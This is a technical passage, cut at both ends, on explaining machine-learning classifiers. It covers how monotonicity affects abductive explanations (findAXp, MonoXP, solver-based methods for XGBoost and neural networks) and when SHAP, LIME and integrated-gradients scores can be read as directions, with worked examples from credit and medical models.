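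If findAXp had started with savings, it would have compared 0 with 8, kept savings fixed, and returned {savings}. This explanation is correct because nobody without savings gets more than 5 points. findAXp can take the features in any order, so it can return a true or a false explanation for the same model and applicant. With the midpoint constraint, an applicant with both advantages gets 9.93 points, and findAXp returns {savings} in either order.

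Not every violation leads to an error. The estimates for the loan applicant in the first section dip at $40,000, but the model rejects her at $30,000 and approves her at $45,000, the two ends of the range, so findAXp correctly keeps income. If the range ended at $40,000, the model would reject her at both ends and findAXp would drop income, although she would get the loan at $35,000.

### Errors in one direction

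Without monotonicity, findAXp can drop a feature that it should keep, but it never keeps a feature without a real counterexample. It keeps a feature only if the two extremes have different classes, so at least one of those classes differs from the original prediction, whether or not the model is monotonic. Removing any feature from the returned set would therefore leave a set that fails on an actual input, but the returned set may already be insufficient.

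If the predictions at the extremes differ when all features are free, findCXp always returns a set of features that can change the prediction, whether or not the classifier is monotone. But the set may be larger than necessary, because findCXp can miss a change of class between the extremes.

An abductive explanation that is too short is harder to notice than one that is too long, because readers generally prefer short explanations. One way to check an explanation is to keep its features fixed, draw random values for the others, and see whether the prediction changes. Like random tests of monotonicity, this check can miss counterexamples. For the alarm at 44 degrees, ten random temperatures between 30 and 45 would all miss the silent range about 24% of the time.

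### Speed and size in the 2021 experiments

Marques-Silva and colleagues implemented their algorithms in a tool, MonoXP, and applied it to monotone classifiers. On fuel consumption data, the classifier was the monotone envelope of a neural network, which Sivaraman and colleagues compute by running a solver for every prediction. MonoXP took an average of 105.92 seconds per case, all but 0.02 seconds of it spent running the classifier. On a diabetes dataset with a monotone tree ensemble, it took 16.36 seconds, again almost entirely for the classifier. Testing only the extreme values makes the search itself fast, but producing an explanation still takes a long time if the model is slow to make predictions.

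These times are for finding all abductive and contrastive explanations of a case, which average 2.35 for fuel consumption and 9.09 for diabetes. Finding all of them is harder than finding one. Even for a monotone classifier with $N$ features, deciding whether a prediction has more than $N/2$ abductive explanations is NP-complete. MonoXP uses a solver for logical formulas to pick a set of features it has not yet covered, then runs findAXp or findCXp from that set. It needs one solver call per explanation and one more to confirm that none is left.

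A second experiment compared MonoXP with Anchors, a black-box method that samples inputs to find conditions under which the prediction rarely changes.

| Dataset | Cases | Calls per explanation, Anchors | Calls per explanation, MonoXP | Average features, Anchors | Average features, MonoXP | Anchors explanations with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy risk | 39 | 1,217 | 24 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 64.1% |
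| Diabetes | 69 | 2,967 | 16 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 18.8% |

MonoXP needed far fewer calls than Anchors, and its explanations were about as short. The last column makes Anchors look worse than it is, because Anchors is designed to find conditions that hold with high probability, while the comparison counts a failure anywhere in the feature space, including at combinations of values that may never occur. Both classifiers were monotone by design, so the experiment does not measure how often findAXp would fail on an ordinary model.

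### Using a solver instead

For a model without monotonicity constraints, a solver can replace the comparison of extremes. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, describe how this works for XGBoost with two classes:

1. Translate each path through each tree into a rule, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below 50,000, this tree returns 1".
2. Add the condition that the sum of all the trees' outputs gives the opposite class from the original prediction.
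3. Fix every feature at its original value. Remove one of these values and ask the solver for an input that satisfies all the conditions.
4. If there is one, it is a counterexample, so put the value back. If there is none, leave the feature free. Continue with the next feature.

This is the same loop as in findAXp, but the solver considers all values of the free features instead of only the lowest and highest.

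One of their example trees shows the difference. It returns −2 below age 25 and 3 from 25 to just under 30. From 30 on, it returns 1 if income is below 50,000 and −1 otherwise. Suppose this tree is the whole model, the class is the sign of its output, and ages range from 18 to 70. For a 20-year-old with an income of 60,000, findAXp would compare −2 at age 18 with −1 at age 70 and drop age. It would then drop income too and return the empty set. A solver would find that a 27-year-old with the same income gets 3, so it would keep age. It would then drop income, because everyone aged 20 gets −2, and return {age}.

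A solver call can take a lot of computation. In the worst case, checking that a set is sufficient is as hard as checking monotonicity, as the network $g$ from the previous section shows. Its output reaches 1 if a logical puzzle has a solution and is 0 everywhere if it has none. If the class is "yes" when $g$ is at least 0.5, then an assignment that does not solve the puzzle has the class "no". The empty set is sufficient for this "no" exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

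Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, argues that such worst cases are rare in practice and notes that solvers for logical formulas routinely handle millions of variables. That is a good reason to try a solver, but it may still be slow on a particular model, as Sivaraman and colleagues' search was on a small network.

### Boosted trees in 2026

Solver-based explanations can be fast for boosted trees of moderate size. In *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy*, Chagas, Viana and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost on 20 features from 120 patients with heart disease caused by a parasite. The solver Z3 took an average of 0.38 seconds to explain a low-risk prediction and 0.32 seconds to explain a high-risk one. Anchors took 0.88 seconds, and LIME took about 0.05.

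They then tested each explanation on 100 artificial patients who shared the explained values and had random values elsewhere. With the solver's explanations, the prediction never changed. With those from Anchors, it stayed the same for 85% of the artificial patients in low-risk cases and 74% in high-risk ones. LIME reached about 98%, but its explanations used ten features each, compared with an average of 6.3 and 3.9 for the solver. The test measures whether an explanation guarantees the prediction, which LIME's weights are not meant to do.

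Chagas and colleagues explained 200 predictions on each of four larger datasets, with 10 to 57 features. They also calculated how close to the cut-off an input can get while still matching an explanation. The table shows the averages for predictions of the positive class.

| Dataset | Features | Features in the explanation | Probability for the explained case | Lowest probability the explanation allows |
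|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10 | 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Adult | 14 | 4.9 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| Spambase | 57 | 13.3 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

The explanations guarantee the predicted class but barely constrain the score. On Spambase, a dataset of emails, an explanation of a confident prediction typically also covers emails that the model barely puts in the same class. Requiring the explanation to preserve at least 75% of the original score, measured in log-odds, raises the lowest probability among the covered emails to 0.89 but increases the average explanation to 19.1 features.

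### Neural networks

Solvers can explain neural networks in the same way. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) encoded small trained networks as logical conditions with arithmetic or as an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, then removed features one at a time.

Limiting how far the free features can move makes the task easier but weakens the guarantee. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) considers only changes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original input. For the alarm at 44 degrees and $\varepsilon = 2$, the empty set is a correct explanation, because the alarm sounds at every temperature from 42 to 45. A reader who missed the limit would draw the same false conclusion as from findAXp's output.

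Another way is to choose a simpler architecture. In a neural additive model, each feature passes through its own small network, and the score is the sum of their outputs, $c_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$. Suppose an applicant's score is 3 points above the cut-off. Freeing feature $i$ can lower her score by at most

$$d_i = f_i(v_i) - \min_z f_i(z),$$

and these losses add up. If the losses for four features are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the lender can free the first two, with a total loss of 1.5, but not a third. The other two features form a sufficient set, and no smaller set would do. The curves $f_i$ can rise and fall freely, provided that a program finds their true minimum and not just their values at the two ends.

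### Minimal is not the same as smallest

findAXp returns a set from which no feature can be removed, but another explanation may have fewer features. Suppose the student also has a project mark of 10. The project alone now guarantees an A, and so do the quiz and exam together. In the order quiz, exam, homework, project, findAXp returns {project}. If it starts with the project, it returns {quiz, exam}.

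El Harzli and colleagues show that finding a smallest abductive explanation is hard even for monotone networks. Their proof uses set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets that together contain every item in a list. For example, suppose a network approves a project team if its members together have six skills. Of the five candidates, Ann has skills 1, 2 and 3, Bob has 4, 5 and 6, and the other three have 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6 respectively. The network has one input per candidate, which is 1 if the candidate is on the team. Each first-layer unit switches on if at least one member has a particular skill, and the output switches on if all six units are on. All weights are non-negative, so the network is fully monotone.

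The network approves the team when all five people are on it. A sufficient set is a group that covers all the skills on its own. The smallest is Ann and Bob. But if findAXp tries removing Ann first and then Bob, it drops both, because the other three also cover all the skills, and returns those three. A fast method that always found the smallest explanation would also solve every set cover problem quickly, and no known method does that.

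Monotonicity still makes it easier to find a smallest abductive explanation. For ReLU networks in general, this problem is thought to be harder than NP-complete problems, because even checking that a proposed set of features is sufficient is hard. For a monotone network, this check takes a single query at the worst extreme, which makes the problem NP-complete. For general networks, the problem stays hard even when the free features can vary only within a limited range. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) adapts its hardness proof to this case by choosing a range wide enough to include both values of every yes/no feature.

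The units in El Harzli and colleagues' proof jump from 0 to 1. They argue that the problem becomes easy if the activation functions are continuous, and give a greedy algorithm that ranks the features by their individual effects. But the algorithm does not always find a smallest explanation. Take the monotone network

$$2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.6\,\mathrm{relu}(x_3)$$

with inputs between 0 and 1 and approval above 1.5. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 2.6, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone guarantee approval, since they contribute 2. The greedy algorithm starts from (0, 0, 0) and tests what each feature adds by itself. Only $x_3$ adds anything, so it comes first, and the algorithm ends up with all three features. findAXp would return the correct pair.

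Continuity also doesn't make the problem easy in general. In the team example, one can replace each jump in the first layer with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The outputs for teams of whole people don't change, so finding the smallest explanation is just as hard.

In El Harzli and colleagues' experiments on loan defaults, the algorithm took about 5 seconds per abductive explanation and returned an average of 27.6 of the 28 features. Smaller explanations may exist, but an applicant can learn almost nothing from one this large. The explanations are large partly because the guarantee has to hold even if every feature outside the explanation takes its most unfavourable value. Contrastive explanations had only 1.8 features on average. The network was 60% accurate, compared with 65.2% for the best models on this dataset, because it had to be monotone in all 28 features, including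 those with no known direction.

### What monotonicity adds

Abductive explanations are defined for any classifier, and a solver can find them for boosted trees and networks that violate monotonicity. If the classifier is monotone, they can be computed quickly from queries alone. Kelly and Chockler criticize logical explanations for depending on strict assumptions about the model, and therefore propose a causal alternative for images. Their criticism applies to how the explanations are computed, not to how they are defined.

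If nothing is assumed about a black-box model, checking an explanation may require testing every possible input. Suppose a lender's model has 20 yes/no features and has rejected every applicant tested so far. The empty set of features explains these rejections only if the model rejects all 1,048,576 possible applicants, and any untested one could be an exception. If the model is fully monotone, it is enough to test the applicant with the highest value in every feature.

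Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, prove more general limits for yes/no features. They assume that every prediction has a sufficient set of at most $k$ features. For monotone functions, a classic algorithm by Angluin finds such a set with one query for each of the $n$ features. Their own algorithm needs on the order of $k^8 \log n$ queries, which is fewer only when $n$ is very large compared with $k$. For functions that may not be monotone, the number of queries can grow exponentially with $k$. Even for monotone functions, an algorithm that sees only random examples can need exponentially many of them. An auditor who has only a record of past decisions therefore cannot rely on the shortcut, even if the lender's model is monotone.

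Fast methods for explaining monotone models with yes/no features existed before findAXp. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) traces them to work by Goldsmith and colleagues in 2005, and extends them to sets of features that preserve the prediction with at least a chosen probability. The extension requires a fast way to count how many combinations of the free features lead to a positive prediction.

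Marques-Silva and colleagues conjecture that fast explanations require full monotonicity. This can only be true of black-box models, since Marques-Silva lists decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers among the models for which a program with access to their internals can quickly find an abductive explanation.

The shortcut can also be used in part when a model is monotone in only some features. If a lender's model is monotone only in income and debt, findAXp can try to free these two and keep all other features fixed. Because more debt lowers the score, the highest debt value goes in the lower input. The proof still holds, so the resulting set is sufficient, though it may include features that a complete search would drop.

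Readers may also assume monotonicity when they apply a correct explanation to other cases. In Chagas and colleagues' heart study, one explanation of a high-risk prediction consists of a left atrial diameter of 4.5 and the exact values of two other measurements. A doctor might conclude that the model would also predict high risk for a patient with a diameter of 5.0 and the same other two values. This would follow if the model's risk class never fell as the diameter increased, because the explanation guarantees a high-risk prediction for the same patient with a diameter of 4.5. However, an ordinary XGBoost model is not guaranteed to behave this way, and the solver has proved the prediction only for a diameter of 4.5.

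## Attribution scores: reading a sign as a direction

An attribution method gives each feature a positive or negative score for its share in one prediction. SHAP and integrated gradients scores are relative to a baseline, so a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, though readers often take it that way. A LIME weight does describe a direction, but only on average over the inputs that LIME samples.

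### How the methods compute their scores

LIME draws inputs $z_1, \dots, z_K$ around the input $x$, queries the model on each, and fits a linear function to the outputs:

$$\min_{a,\,w} \; \sum_k \pi_x(z_k)\,\big(f(z_k) - a - w \cdot z_k\big)^2 + \Omega(w).$$

The factor $\pi_x(z_k)$ gives more influence to samples near $x$, and the penalty $\Omega$ keeps the linear function simple, for instance by favouring weights of zero. The explanation is the list of weights $w_i$.

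Baseline Shapley starts from the output when the features in a set $S$ have their actual values and all others have their baseline values, $v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{-S})$. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The fraction is the share of all $d!$ orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. The widely used SHAP Python package averages these scores over many baselines drawn from a dataset.

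Integrated gradients multiplies the change in a feature by the average slope along the straight line from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt.$$

A LIME weight is a slope, measured in output per unit of the feature. The other scores are amounts of output. A positive one means that the feature's value raises the prediction relative to the reference, as *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) states for SHAP.

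Even in a linear model, a feature can get a negative score when increasing it would raise the output. If each unit of feature $i$ adds $w_i$ to the output, baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both return $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'_i$ is the feature's baseline value. If income has a positive weight, an applicant whose income is below the baseline gets a negative score for it, although a higher income would help her. To infer a direction from the sign, a reader has to know at least which side of the baseline the value is on.

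### The hump function

If a model is not monotone, knowing the baseline is not enough to read the sign of an attribution score as a direction. The hump function from the section on neural networks rises with slope $1$ from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ and then falls with slope $-1$. At $x = 1.5$ its output is 0.5.

With a baseline of 0, the only feature's score is the whole difference between the two outputs, +0.5. Integrated gradients gives the same number by averaging a slope of +1 over the first two thirds of the line and −1 over the last third, so the score is $1.5 \times (\tfrac23 - \tfrac13) = 0.5$. The feature's value is above the baseline and its score is positive, but increasing the value further lowers the output.

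Other settings give different scores for the same input.

| Method and setting | Score at $x = 1.5$ |
|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley or integrated gradients, baseline 0 | +0.5 |
| Baseline Shapley or integrated gradients, baseline 1 | −0.5 |
| SHAP, baselines spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Linear fit, samples from 1.4 to 1.6 | −1 |
| Linear fit, samples from 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Linear fit, samples from 0 to 1.5 | +0.48 |

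The linear fits weight all samples equally. Only the narrow fit returns the actual slope at the input. The fit from 0 to 2 gives the model's only feature a weight of zero because the rise and the fall cancel out. All six numbers are correct, but they measure slightly different things, so a reader needs the setting to interpret any of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that developers should report them with the scores.

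The unconstrained tree for the thirteen loan applicants shows a similar problem with two features. It gives 0 points to an applicant with neither savings nor a high income, 8 to one with savings only, and 5 to anyone with a high income. For an applicant with both, compared with a baseline of neither, adding high income first raises the score from 0 to 5, while adding it after savings lowers the score from 8 to 5. The Shapley score for income is the average of +5 and −3, or +1, even though high income lowers the score by 3 points for this applicant, who has savings.

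### What a monotone model guarantees

Chen proves that both baseline Shapley and integrated gradients give the right sign if the model is monotone. Suppose the output never falls as feature $i$ rises, and the feature's value is at or above its baseline. Every difference in the Shapley formula then comes from raising feature $i$ with the others fixed, so none is negative. No slope in the integrated gradients formula is negative either, so both scores are zero or positive. If the value is below the baseline, both scores are zero or negative by the same reasoning.

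A reader who knows the model is monotone can work out this sign without the explanation, by comparing the feature's value with the baseline. For that reader, the score adds information only about size, not direction.

The second guarantee, demand monotonicity, concerns what happens to the score when the feature rises. Baseline Shapley has it and integrated gradients does not. Chen illustrates the difference with

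$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1 x_2}{x_1 + x_2}$$

and a baseline of zero, where the output is also zero. For positive inputs the function increases in both features. With $x_2$ fixed at 1, the scores are as follows.

| $x_1$ | Output | Integrated gradients for $x_1$ | Integrated gradients for $x_2$ | Shapley for $x_1$ | Shapley for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
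| 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 increases the output by 50% but lowers the integrated gradients score of $x_1$ by 25%. The score is the change in $x_1$ from the baseline multiplied by the average slope in $x_1$ along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and here changing the input changes that line. The slope is 1/4 everywhere on the line to (1, 1) but only 1/16 on the line to (3, 1), so the score falls from 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 to 3 × 1/16 = 3/16.

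Baseline Shapley avoids this because it keeps using the same combinations of the other features. When $x_1$ rises, each difference in the formula changes by the resulting change in $f$, with the other features fixed. In a monotone model, none of these changes is negative. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies this to financial text. If a model treats "strong" as more positive than "stable", baseline Shapley increases the word's score when "strong" replaces "stable", as it should.

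Integrated gradients could gain this guarantee, demand monotonicity, only by losing another of its properties. Sundararajan and Najmi show that baseline Shapley is the only method with demand monotonicity and four other standard properties, and that integrated gradients is the only method with the same four and proportionality. Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), integrated gradients returns 180 and 36, a ratio of exactly 5 to 1, while baseline Shapley returns 170 and 46.

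Chen doubts that demand monotonicity is always needed, and suggests using a person's earlier record as the baseline when only one feature has changed. Since the scores add up to the difference in output, the changed feature then gets the whole difference between the new prediction and the old one. A positive score would mean that this particular change raised the output, even if the model is not monotone.

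### Missing a violation in a credit model

Even with these guarantees, the scores are not a reliable test for monotonicity. Chen trained a small neural network to predict loan default from nine features and computed scores with a baseline of zero. One borrower had made three payments at least 90 days late, one 60 to 89 days late and one 30 to 59 days late. Adding a second payment 30 to 59 days late lowered the predicted chance of default by 0.015, which violates monotonicity.

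Both methods still gave that feature a positive score, and the baseline Shapley score rose. This can happen because the score averages over combinations in which other features are set to zero, and an additional late payment may raise the predicted risk for someone with an otherwise clean record. The integrated gradients score fell, but it can also fall in a monotone model, as in the table above.

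A fall in the baseline Shapley score would have proved a violation, because demand monotonicity rules out such a fall in any monotone model, but a rise does not rule out a violation. Two queries to the network were enough to show that the prediction fell, without any attribution.

### Versions of SHAP that lose the guarantee

SHAP has several versions, which differ in how they fill in the absent features. Averaging baseline Shapley over randomly drawn baselines preserves demand monotonicity, as Sundararajan and Najmi note, because an average of scores that don't fall cannot fall. The conditional version works differently. It averages the model's output only over people who share the known values:

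$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The conditional version gives the same scores as random baselines if the features are independent, but if they are correlated, demand monotonicity can fail even for a linear model. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model $f = 100x + y$ and three equally likely people, with $(x, y)$ equal to (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The average output is 67.3.

For the person at (1, 0), learning only that $y = 0$ raises the expected output to 100, because the one person with $y = 0$ also has $x = 1$. Learning $y$ after $x$ lowers the expected output from 100.5 to 100. The score of $y$ is the average of these two changes, +16.1. For the person at (1, 1), learning only that $y = 1$ lowers the expected output to 51, and learning it after $x$ raises the expected output from 100.5 to 101, so the score is −7.9. The output rises by 1 as $y$ goes from 0 to 1, but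 the score of $y$ falls by 24, from positive to negative.

The conditional version can also give a non-zero score to a feature the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, and the other seven all received non-zero scores.

TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for tree models such as boosted trees, has two settings for absent features. One inserts values from a reference dataset. The other follows both branches at a split on an absent feature and weights them by the number of training examples in each. Sundararajan and Najmi describe this second setting as assuming a feature distribution generated by the tree itself.

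An invented example with sixteen applicants shows how the second setting can reverse a sign. Seven of the eight applicants with a low income have savings, but only one of the eight with a high income does. A tree splits on income, then on savings in both branches. It gives 8 points for savings and 1 for a high income, so it is fully monotone. When savings are left out of the calculation, the low-income branch averages 7 points and the high-income branch 2. Among applicants with savings, a low income therefore gets a score of +1 and a high income −1. With the other setting and the sixteen applicants as the reference data, the scores are −0.5 and +0.5, and their signs match the model.

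*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* describes the choice as roughly between being true to the data and being true to the model. In the example, a low income goes with more points among the sixteen people because most of those with savings have low incomes. A reader who wants to know how the model responds to income needs the setting with reference data.

### Comparing two features

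Readers also compare scores with each other to decide which feature matters more. In some models this order is known in advance, as with the longer and shorter payment delays in the first section. If $a$ counts delays of more than two months and $b$ those of one to two months, strong pairwise monotonicity requires

$$f(a,\, b + c,\, \text{rest}) \le f(a + c,\, b,\, \text{rest})$$

for all inputs and every $c > 0$. Weak pairwise monotonicity requires this only where $a = b$. Chen's example of the weak form is admission to a science degree. If an applicant's maths and verbal scores are equal, an extra point in maths should help at least as much. If her verbal score is far behind, an extra verbal point may help more.

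An explanation that respects strong pairwise monotonicity should give the more serious feature at least as large a score per unit above the baseline as the less serious one. Integrated gradients always meets this condition, because the slope in $a$ (longer delays) is at least the slope in $b$ (shorter delays) at every point on the line from the baseline to the input. Baseline Shapley can fail it, as in Chen's counterexample, $f = \log(1 + 10a + 9b)$ with four longer delays and one shorter delay.

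| Method | Score for 4 longer delays | Score for 1 shorter delay | Per longer delay | Per shorter delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 2.66 | 1.25 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Under baseline Shapley, a longer delay appears to matter about half as much as a shorter one. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens. Baseline Shapley adds all four longer delays at once, so most of them fall on the flat part, which lowers their average attribution. The single shorter delay falls on the steep part whenever it is added first. Integrated gradients raises both features together from zero, so they share the credit for the steep part.

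The total scores are still in the expected order. *Explaining Risks* (2025) states that one feature's total Shapley value is at least as large as another's if adding it always raises the output at least as much, whichever other features are already present. The order reverses when a reader divides the scores by the number of delays, as someone might to decide which late payment to avoid.

Chen found the same reversal in a credit model built to satisfy strong pairwise monotonicity. For a borrower with two payments at least 90 days late and one 60 to 89 days late, baseline Shapley attributed less per payment to the longer delays. In the ordinary neural network, integrated gradients put these two features in the wrong order. This proves that the network violates strong pairwise monotonicity, because integrated gradients cannot produce the wrong order for a model that satisfies it.

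The choice of baseline affects the weak form too. For $4.5x_1 - x_1^2 + 4x_2 - x_2^2$ at (2, 2), both methods give scores of 5 and 4 from a baseline of (0, 0). From a baseline of (1, 0), they give 1.5 and 4, so the second feature now has the larger score, both in total and per unit of change from the baseline. A university could see maths drop in the ranking in the same way if it used its typical admitted student as the baseline, because such students are already good at maths.

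Baseline Shapley is therefore better for following one feature as it rises, while integrated gradients is better for comparing the effects of two features per unit of change. Only baseline Shapley works for boosted trees, because integrated gradients is computed from slopes and a tree's slope is zero almost everywhere.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem with the hump function is general for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, and linear if the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. The theorems also assume that the class of possible models is moderately rich, which roughly means that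 it must be possible to change a model near the input and compensate for the change elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this assumption.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. A user sees the scores and decides between two claims about the model near the input, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. In the worst case, the rate of correct answers when the first claim is true and the rate when the second is true add up to no more than 1, which is no better than ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

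The hump function $f$ and its mirror image $1 - f$ have slopes of −1 and +1 at $x = 1.5$, but SHAP gives both a score of 0 there when its baselines are spread evenly over the range from 0 to 2. Both functions have an output of 0.5 at that input and an average of 0.5 over the range. With a single feature, completeness makes the score equal to the prediction minus the average, and neither depends on the slope at the input.

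The same exchange works for a model with many features if the model is a sum of one function per feature, because SHAP and integrated gradients then score each function separately. The exchange fails if the user knows that the model is monotone, because neither $f$ nor $1 - f$ would be a candidate.

The theorems do not show how often a reader would be wrong about an ordinary model. In experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues also used attributions to decide whether changing a feature would move the prediction in the desired direction and whether the model relied on a spurious feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did better. These three methods are not complete, so the theorems do not cover them.

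Their alternative is to define the question precisely and query the model repeatedly. For the rejected loan applicant in the first section, queries at $35,000, $40,000 and $45,000 would reveal the dip. Testing more features or a larger neighbourhood takes more queries, and sampling can miss rare violations, as with the random tests of monotonicity described earlier. This approach also requires access to the model, so someone who has only the explanation cannot use it.

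In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to the methods that did better. They call an explanation informative if the models that fit both it and the prediction form a less complex set than all the models that fit the prediction. They measure a set's complexity by how well its models can fit random labels. By this definition, gradients are informative about linear functions, because the slope and one output determine the whole function, but not about the set of all differentiable functions.

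Small wiggles in a model's output can give the gradient at a point the opposite sign from the overall trend. The function $x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ never differs from the straight line $x$ by more than 0.001, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. The gradient at a point can therefore be negative even though the output rises with $x$ over any distance a user would care about. Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative if both the slope and the curvature are limited. SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but it is informative about shallow ones. These results concern what an explanation adds to knowledge of the whole model, which is a broader question than whether one sign is right.

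### Evidence from trained models

Recent studies measure how attributions behave in practice, but not all of them measure the direction of an effect. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) measures how often the attribution for each feature of a credit-risk model has its more common sign. The share is 79% of applicants for loan size relative to income, 76% for loan grade, and only 53% for income. The model's output is also most sensitive to income. The paper traces part of the instability to a real interaction, since the model treats income differently when the loan is large.

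But the 53% is not evidence that the model violates monotonicity in income, because a score relative to an average baseline changes sign where income crosses that baseline. Even if the model were fully monotone, half the scores would be negative if half the applicants earned less than the baseline. It would be better to compare the sign of each score with whether the applicant earns more or less than the baseline.

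*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) explains a house's predicted price using another house as the baseline, and checks whether the scores for living area, building grade and traffic noise point in the expected direction. For all three features, Shapley value methods with such paired baselines matched expectations more often than the other versions did. The expected directions are the paper's own assumptions, so a mismatch may come from the model rather than the explanation.

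In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) changed features and compared the effects on the prediction with the features' SHAP scores. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those within 15% of the lowest error, which left 16 for Californian house prices and 27 for wine quality. Changing the feature with the largest SHAP score moved the prediction more than changing the one with the smallest in 94% of cases for housing and 74% for wine. The sizes of the scores were less reliable, as the ratio between the top two failed to match the ratio of the two features' effects in 51% of cases for housing and 70% for wine.

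One test of direction compared pairs of models that had the same top feature according to SHAP. Changing that feature moved the two models' predictions in opposite directions in 1% of cases for housing and 14% for wine. Models with similar accuracy and the same top feature can therefore respond to that feature in opposite directions.

Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that their scores match real effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studies features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from inside a neural network, and compares the features' attribution scores with the measured effects of intervening on those features. In one of its two settings, SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method ranked the features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but all three matched the measured effects poorly. However,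 scores for the individual input predicted the direction of an effect better than global scores did.

### Plots of many scores

Since one SHAP score compares only two points, developers often plot a feature's scores for many people against its values. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) discusses such a plot for a heart disease model. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age, and a 53-year-old has a score of about zero. A doctor may conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for the first patient if he were older, or that predicted risk generally rises with age. However, the paper shows a case in which the plot rises while the patient's prediction falls.

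A model with two features shows how this can happen. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, where $x_2$ is 2 for 80% of people and −1 for the other 20%. As $x_1$ increases, the prediction changes with slope 2 for the majority and −1 for the minority, so the average slope is 1.4. With two features and baselines drawn from the data, the slope of a person's SHAP score for $x_1$ is halfway between the person's own slope and this average. For the minority, it is $(-1 + 1.4)/2 = +0.2$, so their score for $x_1$ rises while their prediction falls. Their score for $x_2$ falls with slope −1.2, and the two slopes add up to the prediction's slope of −1.

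The plot is reliable if the model is additive, meaning it sums one function per feature. Each SHAP score then depends only on its own feature, so the plot has exactly the shape of that feature's function, whether or not the function is monotonic. For the hump function, the plot would rise until $x = 1$ and then fall, so a reader would see the reversal, which the single score of +0.5 doesn't show.

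Few models are additive everywhere, but some are nearly additive among similar people. Suppose that, within a group of similar people, each feature's SHAP score has an average variance of at most $\varepsilon$ among those with the same value of that feature. Günther and colleagues prove that an additive model can then reproduce the group's predictions with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1. This bound limits only the average error, so individual predictions could still move the wrong way.

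They therefore propose an explanation card that adds a direct check. The provider takes the 50 people most similar to the patient, varies age for each of them with all other features fixed, and draws the largest and smallest changes in prediction around the SHAP plot. If these two lines are close together, the doctor can use the plot to estimate how the prediction would change, but if they are far apart, the doctor should not use it that way. The lines come from individual curves like those in an ICE plot, so the card's evidence about direction comes from querying the model, not from the SHAP scores.

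*φ-Table* (2025) also reports direction separately from importance. It lists the size of each feature's SHAP scores next to a coefficient with an uncertainty interval. If the interval includes zero, the table marks the direction as ambiguous, however important the feature is. Even when the interval excludes zero, the coefficient describes an average over the data, so it can hide individual violations, as a partial dependence plot can.

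## Credit denials: telling applicants what to change

US lenders must give a rejected applicant their principal reasons, but they do not have to show her attribution scores or plots. Many researchers instead favour counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to approval. Barocas and colleagues argue that either kind of explanation can mislead her if the model is not monotone.

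### What lenders must disclose

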